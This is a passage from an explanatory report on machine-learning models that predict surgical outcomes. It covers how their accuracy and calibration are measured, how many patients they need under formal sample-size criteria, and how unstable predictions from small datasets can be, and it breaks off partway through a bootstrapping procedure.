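# Machine-learning predictions of surgical outcomes: sample size, validity at other hospitals, and overreliance by clinicians

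## What do surgical outcome models predict, and how is their accuracy measured?

A surgical outcome model is a formula or algorithm that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood results, diagnosis and the planned operation, to estimate the probability of a particular result after surgery. The result may be death within 30 days, a complication, a stay in intensive care, or an intended benefit such as pain relief. Surgeons and anaesthetists used simple scores of this kind long before machine learning. Machine learning changed how researchers find the formula, by having a computer program search past patients' records for the combination of facts that best matches their outcomes.

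Hospitals want such estimates because surgery is common and sometimes goes badly. Surgeons perform more than 310 million major operations a year worldwide, as many as 15% lead to complications, and overall death rates range from 0.79% to 5.7%, according to figures cited in *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality* (Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians usually see a prediction through a decision support tool, which is software that shows a model's output to someone making a treatment decision.

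### Outcomes, and the decisions they feed

Clinicians in design sessions held by Ren and colleagues named the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator as the most commonly used tool. The American College of Surgeons runs it on data from its National Surgical Quality Improvement Program, a registry to which participating hospitals report their operations. A clinician enters the procedure and some facts about the patient, and the calculator returns risks for up to 19 outcomes within 30 days and a predicted length of stay. Other tools are narrower. *Preoperative risk prediction tools that predict morbidity risk in adults undergoing surgery* reviewed 14 that hospitals in Wales use, including tools for heart complications, lung complications and nausea after an anaesthetic. It found none that predicted complications adequately across all surgical specialties.

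Many outcomes that patients care about come more than 30 days after surgery. Spine researchers predict scores on questionnaires about pain and function. In one model of lumbar fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae in the lower back, a good result meant an improvement of more than 12.7 points on a standard disability questionnaire six months after the operation. Epilepsy researchers predict whether a patient will be free of seizures after a year. A Danish model for bowel cancer surgery predicts death within one year.

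These predictions feed several different decisions. The most basic is whether to operate at all: *Advancing preoperative planning technology in total joint arthroplasty*, which presents a one-year mortality calculator for hip and knee replacement, suggests that a very high risk may prompt a surgeon to reconsider the timing of the operation or look at alternatives to it. A prediction can also bear on which operation to do. ADNEX, a model for women with an ovarian tumour, estimates the probability that the tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use that figure to choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. (Strictly speaking ADNEX predicts a diagnosis and not an outcome, but the decision is a surgical one, and the arithmetic is the same.)

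Risk estimates can also help staff prepare patients for surgery. The Danish model sorts patients into four risk groups, each with its own package of care. University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* (2025) describes how the tool helps staff plan physical training before the operation, and treatment and home visits after it. Finally, a risk estimate can help staff decide whether a patient recovers on an ordinary ward, in a unit with closer monitoring, or in one of the "surgical hubs" that handle large numbers of simple, low-risk operations. Wale and colleagues found no study of how well any tool identifies patients suitable for a hub.

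### Large routine datasets and small specialist ones

These tools use two different kinds of model. One kind is built from records that hospitals or registries already collect in very large numbers. Cohen, Liu and colleagues trained the general-purpose version of the American calculator on 80% of 5,020,713 patient records and kept the rest for testing. Ren and colleagues developed MySurgeryRisk from 508,097 hospital stays at 14 institutions in Florida. It takes 99 variables directly from the electronic record, so nobody has to type anything in, and it predicts intensive care admission, mechanical ventilation, kidney injury and death in hospital. The Danish team used registry data on 18,403 patients.

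The other kind comes from a single specialist unit. *Predicting seizure outcome after epilepsy surgery* (Eriksson, Ripart and colleagues, 2023) covers every child who had a first operation to remove or disconnect the brain tissue causing seizures at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London between 2000 and 2018. Over those 19 years, this major centre operated on 797 such children, about 42 a year, and the one-year outcome was available for 709 of them. The dataset is large for the field, where most earlier machine-learning models for the same outcome had fewer than 100 patients.

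Rarity is only one reason for such small numbers. Predicting the outcome of epilepsy surgery requires information from brain scans, recordings of electrical activity and years of medication history, which the researchers had to extract from each child's medical records. The outcome isn't known for a year, and some families drop out of contact. Large registries can't fill the gap because they rarely follow patients for long enough. According to ACS NSQIP's *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions*, the American programme collects complications only for the first 30 days, so even five million of its records don't show whether patients had seizures or back pain a year later.

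Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *AI enabled decision support systems in epilepsy surgery a scoping review* that 80% of 145 studies used fewer than 100 patients and about two thirds relied entirely on private data. However, most of the 145 studies aimed to locate the source of the seizures, and only 11 assessed or predicted results after surgery. Small datasets also appear well beyond epilepsy. *Supervised machine learning-based bias risk of prognostic models*, a systematic review of hip and knee replacement, covers 32 studies, 18 of them single-centre, with samples ranging from 100 to 424,354 patients. These operations are among the most common, so rarity can't explain the small samples.

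*Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on the Management of Lumbar Degenerative Pathology* describes a model, developed from 135 patients at one centre, that predicted persistent back pain after spinal fusion. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another model, developed from more than 80,000 patients with the same spinal condition, predicted 30-day adverse events and scored 0.70. The scores aren't really comparable because the models predict different things. There is also reason to distrust a high score from only 135 patients, whatever the model predicts.

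### Training, overfitting and validation

Training a model means choosing its numbers so that its predictions fit the development data, the patients whose outcomes the researchers already know. In logistic regression, the traditional method, each predictor gets a weight, and the weighted sum gives the logarithm of the odds of the outcome:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the patient's risk, the x's are facts such as age, and the b's are the weights to be estimated. A weight of 0.7 on diabetes means that diabetes roughly doubles the odds. A random forest instead grows hundreds of decision trees, each on a different random sample of the patients, and averages their predictions. Boosting also uses trees but builds them one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost, the method behind MySurgeryRisk, is a popular version of boosting.

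Trees can pick up curved relationships and combinations of predictors that a plain regression misses unless someone adds them. The gain so far looks modest. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Logistic Regression for Postoperative Mortality Prediction* (Escandón-Villalobos, Elguezabal-Rodelo and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies that compared both approaches on the same patients. It found an advantage for machine learning of about 0.06 on the 0.5-to-1 scale for death within 30 days and 0.05 for death within 90 days. It rated none of the 11 studies as having a low risk of bias. In the London epilepsy data, machine learning had no advantage. Logistic regression scored 0.72, while XGBoost and a small neural network each scored 0.70.

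Whatever the method, the program can't tell a real pattern from a coincidence. If the three patients in a small dataset who happened to have surgery on a Friday all did badly, a flexible enough model will count Fridays as a danger. This is overfitting: learning chance features of the development data that do not hold in new patients. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, demonstrated it on a trial of 20,207 injured patients, 3,089 of whom died. They built models to predict death from 14 predictors, ten of which were pure noise with no relation to the outcome, and they did so over and over on random samples of different sizes, starting at 200 patients. A model built on the full dataset scored 0.815. The models from small samples, scored on the same patients that had trained them, came out anywhere from 0.7 to just under 1, and on average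 far too high. With very large samples the exaggeration all but vanished. (How many patients a given model needs is a calculation in its own right.)

So researchers have to test a model on something other than its own training cases. Internal validation uses patients from the same source. The obvious way is to set some aside at random, say 30%, and many authors present this as a strength. Collins and colleagues think it is a mistake in most studies: with 200 patients it leaves 140 to build the model and 60 to test it, too few for either job. They prefer bootstrapping, which runs as follows:

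1. Build the model on all the patients and note its score.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size at random from those patients, allowing repeats, and build a fresh model on it in exactly the same way.
3. Score the fresh model on its own sample and then on the original patients. The drop between the two scores estimates how much overfitting flatters the result.
4. Repeat this some 500 times, average the drop, and subtract it from the score in step 1.

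Cross-validation is a similar method. The London team split the children in their data into ten groups, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each group had been the test set once. Their logistic regression averaged 0.72, but its score ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 across the ten groups, which suggests how unreliable a score from a single small test set can be.

Internal validation can only show how a model would perform on more patients of the same sort. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, distinguish it, as a check for overfitting, from external validation, which tests whether the model also works for patients from another place or time. External validation is much rarer, and 30 of the 32 hip and knee studies stopped at internal validation. Some tests fall between the two. Ren and colleagues divided their half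 million hospital stays by date, training on 70% and testing on the final 20%, which tests whether the model still works over time but not whether it works at a hospital outside the network. "Validated" therefore means little by itself, and Collins and colleagues call the word arguably misleading, since performance will vary from place to place and no study can prove a model valid everywhere.

### Discrimination and calibration

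The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination on a scale from 0.5 to 1. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. For outcomes that either happen or don't, the AUROC equals the c statistic.

The AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients by risk. Suppose three patients have true risks of 2%, 5% and 20%, and a model doubles them to 4%, 10% and 40%. The order stays the same, so the AUROC does not change. But the third patient may refuse an operation because of the inflated risk, and if the hospital reserves intensive care beds for patients at 10% or more, the second will take a bed meant for a sicker patient. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues,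 2024) gives a more extreme example. If every ADNEX risk were divided by 100, surgeons would advise even women who almost certainly have cancer against extensive surgery, yet the AUROC would stay the same.

A model is well calibrated if, among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 go on to have the outcome. The crudest check of calibration compares the number of patients who had the outcome with the sum of their predicted risks. When Van Calster and colleagues tested the ADNEX model on 894 women outside its development data, 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted. Its predictions were therefore too low on average, despite an excellent AUROC of 0.91.

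A second check is the calibration slope, which measures whether the predictions are too spread out. Researchers fit a new logistic regression with the model's log-odds as the only predictor, and the slope is the weight on that predictor. The ideal is 1. When the slope is below 1, high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. If half of all patients have the outcome and the slope is 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of about 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of about 25%. Overfitting typically produces a slope below 1, because a model that has fitted coincidences in its data makes predictions that are too extreme in both directions. The slope can miss errors that the check on totals would catch. The doubled model above would have a slope close to 1, because doubling small risks raises all their log-odds by nearly the same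 amount and barely changes their spread.

A calibration plot shows both faults. It plots predicted risk against observed frequency, and a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The plots for MySurgeryRisk stay close to the diagonal for risks up to 40%, but above 50% the predictions of ventilation and death tend to be too high. This error matters most for the patients whose surgeons are most likely to be reconsidering the operation.

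### Net benefit and the 2025 guidance

Whether clinicians should act on a model's predictions depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, as well as on the model's discrimination and calibration. A common decision threshold for ADNEX is 10%, meaning that the recommended treatment changes when the predicted risk reaches 10%. A surgeon who adopts this threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every one on a woman with cancer, and so in effect treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary operation. Clinicians weigh these harms differently, and when the researchers consulted doctors from several countries, the thresholds the doctors considered reasonable ranged from 5% to 40%.

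Net benefit builds that exchange rate into the score. It is the benefit from correct treatment minus the weighted harm from unnecessary treatment:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

where n is the number of patients and t the threshold. At 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women. Of these, 414 had cancer and 164 did not, which gives 0.463 − 0.183 × 1/9, or 0.44. The number means little until it has a rival. Extensive surgery for all 894 women would have reached all 434 cancers at the price of 460 unnecessary operations, for a net benefit of 0.43. So the model wins, but narrowly. It spares 296 women an operation they didn't need, which at nine to one is worth about 33 cancers, and it misses 20. A model with an AUROC of 0.91 can have so slim an edge because nearly half of these women had cancer, and at a threshold as low as 10% operating on everyone was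 already a fairly good policy. With poor calibration around the threshold, net benefit can fall below that of treating everyone or no one, and then the model does harm.

*The Lancet Digital Health* published Van Calster and colleagues' paper as formal guidance in December 2025, under the title *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*. It reviews 32 measures and lists four items as essential to report: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit across a range of thresholds, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. The last plot shows how many patients have a clearly high or low predicted risk and how many fall in between.

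The guidance assesses each measure by two criteria. A measure should be "proper", which means that no wrong set of probabilities can be expected to score better than the correct ones. It should also either assess purely statistical performance or properly account for the consequences of errors, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures meet both criteria. Plain accuracy, the share of patients whom a model classifies correctly, isn't one of them. In the MySurgeryRisk test data, 797 deaths followed 97,532 operations, so a rule that predicts survival for everybody would be right 99.2% of the time without identifying any of the deaths. When researchers recalibrated the ADNEX model, adjusting its risks to fit the outcomes in the new patients, every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy and most measures like it got markedly worse, so choosing by accuracy would have meant keeping the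 inferior version.

Some researchers argue that the AUROC makes models of rare events look better than they are. They prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which leaves out the patients whom a model correctly identifies as low risk. Van Calster and colleagues reject this argument for medicine, where sparing people needless treatment is a main aim. They also say that no AUROC value marks a model as useful. The Welsh review nonetheless follows the common practice of grading 0.7 as fair, 0.8 as good and 0.9 as excellent.

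MySurgeryRisk's AUROC of 0.95 for predicting death would be rated "excellent". At the cut-off its developers report, it flags 91% of the patients who go on to die, but only 4% of the patients it flags do die. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to an extra blood test, but much less so if it leads a surgeon to cancel the operation. The cut-off, a risk of 1%, seems to come from the Youden index, a formula that gives equal importance to catching deaths and avoiding false alarms. The guidance advises against using the index for that reason. Ren and colleagues list eight measures and plots for judging their model, but not net benefit.

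## How many patients does a model need?

For two decades, most researchers followed a rule of thumb that a model needs at least ten events for every predictor, where an event is a patient who has the outcome. To predict death after an operation from 10 predictors, they needed 100 deaths. If 5% of patients died, that meant collecting records on 2,000 patients. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule to a 1996 simulation study by Peduzzi and colleagues.

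Later simulations gave different numbers. Some found that five events per predictor were enough, provided the predictors were only weakly correlated and the fitting method limited the size of their weights. Others found that it took 10 to 20 to control overfitting, or 20 to estimate the AUROC accurately. The studies disagreed because the number needed also depends on factors that the rule of ten events per predictor leaves out, such as how strongly the predictors are related to the outcome. Weak predictors are harder to distinguish from chance, so models that use them need more patients. In 2020, Riley and colleagues argued against the rule in a *BMJ* paper for clinicians, *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, on the grounds that the right number depends on the setting. Researchers still use the rule as a quick check of whether a project is feasible,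 but statisticians no longer recommend it as a target.

### The three criteria

Richard Riley, a statistician at the University of Birmingham, and colleagues published the replacement in 2019. For a yes-or-no outcome, it has three criteria. Researchers calculate how many patients they need to meet each one and use the largest number.

The first criterion limits overfitting:

n = P / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

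Here n is the number of patients in the development data, P is the number of predictor parameters and ln is the natural logarithm. S is the shrinkage, the factor by which researchers would have to multiply the model's weights to undo its overfitting. It is also the expected calibration slope in new patients, and the usual target is 0.9. R² is the Cox-Snell R², which measures how much better the model explains the outcomes than giving every patient the average risk. The formula uses the R² that the model would achieve in new patients, which researchers have to estimate in advance from earlier models.

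Researchers can easily undercount P. A yes-or-no predictor such as diabetes takes one parameter, but a predictor with three categories takes two, and age takes at least two if its effect is curved. Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model*, give the example of a lung cancer model with 37 candidate predictors and 49 parameters. If 5% of patients have the outcome and the expected AUROC is 0.68, the model needs 21,586 patients, or about 22 events per parameter. The count also has to include predictors the researchers tested and dropped, because each of those could have matched the data by chance.

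Now take a surgical example. A hospital wants to predict complications that affect 15% of its patients, using 20 parameters, and similar models elsewhere have an AUROC of about 0.75. Few papers report the Cox-Snell R², but statisticians can derive it from the AUROC and the overall risk, and in this case it comes to 0.1033. Putting that into the formula:

n = 20 / (−0.1 × ln(1 − 0.1033/0.9)) = 20 / (0.1 × 0.1219) ≈ 1,640

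About 246 of the 1,640 patients would have a complication, or 12 per parameter. The old rule would have required only 200 complications, or about 1,330 patients. If weaker predictors lowered the expected AUROC to 0.65, a model with the same 20 parameters would need about 4,800 patients, with 36 complications per parameter. That is more than three times as many as under the old rule.

The formula compares how well a model fits its own data with how well it would fit by chance. Statisticians measure this fit with the likelihood ratio χ². Twenty useless predictors would score about 20 by chance, so if a model with 20 predictors scores 200, about a tenth of its apparent success is luck, and the shrinkage is roughly 1 − 20/200 = 0.9. Each patient in the example adds about 0.122 to the score, so reaching 200 takes about 200/0.122, or 1,640, patients.

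With 300 patients, the same model would score about 54, of which 20 would be due to chance, and the shrinkage would fall to about 0.63. If the model is right on average, a patient with a predicted risk of 50% would have an actual risk of roughly 34%. To reach a shrinkage of 0.9 with 300 patients, the team would have to cut the model from 20 parameters to 3.

The second criterion limits the difference between the model's apparent fit to its development data and its fit after correction for overfitting to at most 0.05, measured by Nagelkerke's R². This measure divides the Cox-Snell R² by its highest possible value. For an outcome that occurs in 15% of patients, that maximum is 0.57, so a Cox-Snell R² of 0.1033 is about 18% of the maximum. In the example, about 650 patients are enough to meet this criterion.

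The third criterion is that the data should be able to fix the overall risk to within five percentage points either way:

n = (1.96 / 0.05)² × φ(1 − φ)

where φ is the proportion of patients who have the outcome and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. For 15% this gives 196 patients. It is the easiest criterion to meet, and some published models still can't meet it. The back pain model mentioned earlier, developed from 135 patients, would pass only if fewer than one patient in ten had persistent pain.

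The minimum is 1,640 patients, the largest of the three numbers. A unit that performs about 42 operations a year, like the London epilepsy centre, would need 39 years to collect that many.

### Why flexible methods need more

The formula assumes ordinary logistic regression, in which P is the number of weights. A random forest has no equivalent number. Each of its trees searches through the predictors and their possible cut-offs at every branch, and each search is another chance to mistake a coincidence for a pattern. A forest with 20 predictors can therefore have far more freedom to fit the data than a regression with 20 weights. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues, 2025) notes that many machine-learning methods have no established sample size formula. Researchers who use them have to rely on simulation, or check whether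 performance levels off as they add patients.

*A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) tested how sample size affects a model's performance. The researchers used simulated records of women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, and generated the outcomes from a known formula with nine predictors and ten parameters. The formula had an AUROC of 0.76, and 68% of the women had an adverse outcome. The 2019 criteria required at least 456 women. The researchers drew 1,000 samples of that size and 1,000 samples of 75, built a model on each, and tested every model on the same 100,000 women.

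| Method | Average AUROC, 75 women | Average AUROC, 456 women | Average calibration slope, 75 women | Average calibration slope, 456 women | Chance of a slope between 0.9 and 1.1, 456 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 36% |
| Lasso regression | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 53% |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 1.63 | 0% |
| Random forest, deep trees | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0% |
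| Boosting, deep trees | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0% |

Ordinary logistic regression had an average slope of 0.89 with 456 women, almost exactly what the formula predicts. The tree-based methods were far from that value. Boosting had a slope of 0.22, which means its predictions were far too extreme. With 456 women, the shallow forest's predictions were instead too close to the average.

The test put tree-based models at somewhat of a disadvantage. The outcomes came from a regression formula, so the data contained no hidden combinations of predictors for a forest to detect, and the boosting model used trees 15 levels deep, which is a lot for 456 patients. Regression can perform poorly on data with strongly curved relationships and interactions. Shamsutdinova and colleagues compared published methods on three clinical examples and found that logistic regression needed more than 20,000 patients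 when its form didn't match the way the outcomes arose. Even so, machine-learning methods in their comparison needed on average five to ten times as many patients as regression. A team that plans to use XGBoost should treat 1,640 patients as a bare minimum, because even a simpler model would be unsafe with fewer.

The formula can also underestimate the number of patients needed for regression itself. It assumes that each patient contributes a similar amount of information about the weights, which is not true when a model separates patients well and its predicted risks range from near 0 to near 1. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, report that the sample size may need to rise by 20% at an AUROC of 0.8, by 50% at 0.85 and by 100% at 0.9. They suggest entering a lower AUROC to compensate. For an outcome that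 affects 10% of patients and a model with 10 predictors, a researcher who expects an AUROC of 0.85 would enter 0.804.

### An average is not a guarantee

A target slope of 0.9 is an average over all the datasets a team might have collected, but the team will collect only one. In the pre-eclampsia simulation, lasso regression (which pulls weights towards zero to counter overfitting) had a nearly perfect average slope of 0.95 with 75 women. But the slopes of individual models ran from 0 to 3.18, so a team could infer almost nothing about its own model from the average.

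Pavlou and colleagues therefore look for the sample size that gives at least an 80% chance of an acceptable slope, which they define as one between 0.85 and 1.15. The change matters most for models with few predictors, because their samples under the old formula are so small. For an outcome that occurs in 10% of patients and an AUROC of 0.7, a four-predictor model built on the number of patients recommended by the old formula had an acceptable slope only 54% of the time. Reaching 80% took 2.7 times as many patients. With 18 or more predictors, the old and new calculations gave roughly the same sample size.

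This weakens the case for using fewer predictors when a hospital has little data. By Pavlou and colleagues' approximation, the 20-parameter complication model built on 1,640 patients has roughly a 75% chance of an acceptable slope. The 3-parameter version built on 300 patients has only about a 56% chance, even though it also satisfies the 2019 formula.

The researchers tested the method on the records of 16,679 patients who had heart valve surgery in Great Britain and Ireland between 1995 and 2003, of whom 7% died in hospital. For a model with 11 predictors and an AUROC of 0.73, the average-based calculation gave a required sample size of 2,250 patients and the probability-based one gave 2,740. They then drew 200 samples of each size from the records, built a model on each and tested it on the remaining patients, and found that both calculations performed as intended.

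Shrinking a model's weights after fitting only partly makes up for having too few patients. It brings the average slope close to 1, but the team must estimate the right amount of shrinkage from the same small dataset. In one simulation by Pavlou and colleagues, with six predictors, shrinkage raised the chance of an acceptable slope only from 60% to 65%. With ten predictors it helped more, cutting the number of patients needed from 2,460 to about 2,000. They advise calculating the sample size as if there were no shrinkage, then using shrinkage anyway unless the model has very few predictors.

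The 2026 framework extends this way of thinking to any method and any measure of performance. Researchers first write down a reference model, their best guess at the true relationship between predictors and outcome, and use it to create a large artificial population. They draw a development sample of the size they are considering, build a model exactly as they plan to build the real one, and test it on the population. After a thousand or so repetitions they can read off two kinds of result:

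- Degradation is the performance of the developed model minus that of the true model, with both tested in the same population. Logistic regression built on 75 women lost 0.08 of AUROC on average, and on 456 women 0.01.
- Assurance is the probability that one dataset of the chosen size will produce a model that meets a stated target.

Degradation is how much worse a team's model performs than the one it could have built with unlimited data. It differs from optimism, which is how much overfitting inflates a model's measured performance. A team can use bootstrapping to correct its reported performance for optimism and still have a badly degraded model.

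The required sample size depends heavily on the target. For a version of ridge regression, another method that shrinks weights, 456 women gave a 70% chance of a calibration slope between 0.85 and 1.15, and about 1,000 gave a 90% chance. Looking only at net benefit could have misled the researchers into thinking 75 women were enough. At that size, the average model kept about 92% of the true model's net benefit, but Riley and colleagues explain that treating every woman without a model would have kept 88%, because the average risk was 68% and the decision threshold was 50%. Stable predictions for individual patients and small subgroups require even larger samples.

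Useless predictors raise the requirement too. When the researchers added ten candidate predictors unrelated to the outcome, the chance that a ridge model built on 75 women would keep at least 90% of the net benefit fell from around 70% to 14%. Surgical teams with electronic records often have dozens of extra variables available, and adding them to see if they help increases the number of patients the model needs.

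Shamsutdinova and colleagues have built a similar calculation into a free software package called pmsims. The user specifies the type of model, the predictors, the performance expected with unlimited data and the largest acceptable drop from it. The program simulates datasets of different sizes to estimate a learning curve, which shows how performance changes as the number of patients grows. To save computing time, it tests mostly sizes near the likely answer and estimates the curve between them statistically. It then returns the smallest sample size at which 80% of models stay within the acceptable drop. Regression is built in, but users have to write some code for most machine-learning methods.

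These tools can still give very different sample sizes. For a model with 10 predictors, an AUROC of 0.82 and an outcome that occurs in 6.3% of patients, pmsims gave 3,510 patients, while samplesizedev, the package by Pavlou and colleagues, gave 940 for the same kind of target. The results were much closer in the other two examples (4,198 against 5,047, and 1,439 against 1,857). But a nearly fourfold difference can determine whether a project goes ahead, and a team that reports only the smaller number will seem better prepared than it is.

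### Missing data and wrong assumptions

All the calculations so far assume complete records, which hospitals rarely have. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, simulated 240 situations with ten predictors and an outcome that occurred in 20% of patients, for which the 2019 criteria gave a minimum of 897 patients. With complete data, 53% of models had a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. When 40% to 60% of patients lacked at least one value, fewer than 40% of models did. Deleting the incomplete records gave the worst results. Filling the gaps with estimates from the patient's other values worked better, but in the worst cases it still took twice the minimum number of patients to match the stability of complete data.

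As a rough correction, Martin and colleagues suggest dividing the minimum by 1 − π, where π is the proportion of patients with missing data. If a fifth of the records in the complication example were incomplete, 1,640 would become 2,050. They prefer a full simulation where possible. In a second test, they planned a 21-parameter model for deaths in intensive care, imitating an American dataset in which 22% of the data was missing. With the minimum of 2,836 patients, the chance of a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 was below 45%, both with complete data and with every method of handling missing data. This was mostly because the minimum was set to meet its target only on average. Doubling the sample raised the chance above 70%, except when the researchers deleted incomplete records.

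A wrong guess about the AUROC can do more harm than missing data. Legha, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential sample size calculations and learning curves safeguard the robust development*, planned a model for acute kidney injury in intensive care with six predictors. An earlier study suggested an AUROC of 0.78, which gave a minimum of 342 patients. The actual AUROC was 0.67, for which the same formula gives 994 patients. A guess of 0.60 would have given 2,931.

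Their remedy is to recalculate during recruitment. The team sets a stopping rule in advance, rebuilds the model each time another 100 patients complete follow-up, and uses bootstrapping to estimate how much it overfits. Recruitment ends when the model has met the rule at two checks in a row. Legha and colleagues simulated this process by adding existing records in random order. The corrected slope was 0.51 with 100 patients, 0.78 with 300, which was close to the planned total, and 0.9 with 1,100. Under rules that also required stable predicted risks for individual patients, recruitment would have stopped at about 1,800.

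The approach only helps a team that is still collecting patients, and the thresholds in the stopping rule are a matter of judgement. It is also harder to use when the outcome of surgery takes a long time to appear. If the model predicts freedom from seizures a year after the operation, every check runs a year behind recruitment, and the surgeons may have operated on many more patients than the model needed, or still be far short, before the team finds out. A team working from an existing database can't recruit more patients, but it can draw the same learning curve and see whether performance is still improving once all the patients are included.

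### How often studies reach the minimum

Tsegaye and colleagues reviewed 36 machine-learning studies in cancer care published in December 2022. Only one justified its sample size. Seventeen reported enough information to apply the three 2019 criteria, and 5 of those met all three. Another 3 had enough patients to estimate the overall risk but not to control overfitting, and 9 met none of the criteria. The median sample size required to meet the criteria was 1,981 patients for the 17 studies. Across all 36, the median number of patients used for training was 310.

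The median shortfall was 302 events. The true shortfall is probably larger, because the criteria are for regression and all the studies used more flexible methods. The reviewers also had to rely on the AUROCs that the studies reported. Small studies tend to overstate these, which makes the minimum look smaller. When the reviewers assumed more cautiously how strong the models were, only 3 of the 17 passed.

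Some of the shortage arose because studies didn't train on all their patients. Most set aside part of their data for testing, typically a quarter, and many dropped every patient with a missing value. The six studies that reported how many they dropped had excluded 69% of their patients in total. Yet if all 17 studies had trained on every available patient, the median shortfall would still have been 265 events. The amount of data needed also depends on the number of candidate predictors. Studies considered a median of 38 and kept 10 in the final model, so a reader who counts only the predictors in the published formula will badly underestimate how much data the study needed.

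The one study that justified its sample size used a learning curve. Its model was trained on 399 patients with 25 predictors. The sample was judged adequate because the gap between training error and test error stopped changing after about 200 patients, but a gap can stop changing while it is still wide.

This is a small sample from one month and one specialty, and this report has no equivalent count for surgery. The surgical datasets described earlier give little reason to expect better. Most of the epilepsy studies had fewer than 100 patients, and 100 patients are enough for only one parameter in a model with an AUROC of 0.75 that predicts an outcome occurring in 15% of patients.

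*Importance of sample size on the quality and utility* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) gives seven reasons why inadequate samples are harmful when training and evaluating a model. It also connects sample size to at least three of the ten principles of good machine-learning practice issued by the American, British and Canadian regulators. A trade-press summary, *The Impact of Sample Size on AI Prediction Models*, lists four problems with small datasets. The data may not represent the patients the model is meant for. The resulting model is unstable and its risk estimates are poorly calibrated, which makes it less useful for decisions. A team with too few patients to train a good model usually also has too few left to detect these problems.

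A hospital with far too few patients can pool records with other hospitals, cut the number of candidate predictors before looking at the data, or wait until it has more patients. It can also adapt an existing model, since there often is one. Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues cite more than 900 published models for decisions about breast cancer alone.

### Patients for a validation study

Testing a finished model requires a separate sample size calculation. The sample must be large enough to measure the model's performance precisely, but it doesn't need to limit overfitting because the model no longer changes. An older rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. In the third article of the *BMJ* series on model evaluation, Riley and colleagues advise against such rules, warn that many validation studies are too small to give reliable answers, and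 show how to tailor the calculation to the model and setting. The calculation can be run with a companion program, pmvalsampsize.

For the complication model, the easiest thing to measure is discrimination. About 710 patients would fix an AUROC of 0.75 to within 0.05 either way. Calibration takes more. For the crudest check, the ratio of observed to predicted complications, the standard error of the logarithm is approximately

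√((1 − φ) / (φ × n))

To measure the ratio to within about 10%, the hospital would need around 2,180 patients, 327 of them with a complication. Under the old rule it could have stopped at 100 complications, or 667 patients. With so few patients, a perfectly calibrated model could easily appear to predict 17% too few complications or 20% too many.

The calibration slope is even harder to measure precisely. Estimating it to within 0.2 would take roughly 1,000 patients, and to within 0.1 about 4,100, based on the approximation that Pavlou and colleagues use for its variance. The hospital might therefore need more patients to test its model properly than to build it, and for an external validation all the test patients would have to come from somewhere else.

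The cancer studies fell far short of these numbers. Their internal test sets had a median of 176 patients and, among studies that reported them, 42 events. With a test set of that size, an estimated AUROC of 0.75 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.83.

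## What does training on a few hundred patients mean for the individual patient?

The AUROC and the calibration slope describe how a model performs across many patients. Each patient gets a single predicted risk, which depends partly on which patients were in the development data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its last 300 patients, and the model gives a woman a 12% risk of complications. If a different 300 people had come to the hospital, the same method might have given the same woman a 25% risk. Statisticians use the term "instability" for how much a patient's predicted risk would change if the model were trained on a different sample of the same size.

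Instability is uncertainty about a predicted risk, such as 12%, and it differs from ordinary uncertainty about the outcome. Ordinary uncertainty remains even if the 12% is correct, because about 12 in 100 patients with the same recorded facts will have a complication, and even a perfect model can't identify which 12.

### Measuring instability

A hospital can't go back and collect another 300 patients to check. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend imitating the missing samples with bootstrapping, the resampling method that researchers also use to correct for overfitting. (Altman and Andersen had done something similar with a survival model in 1989.) The procedure runs as follows:

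1. Build the model on all the patients and record each patient's predicted risk.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size.
3. Build a new model on that sample, repeating every part of the original method, including any selection of predictors and any tuning.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every original patient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.

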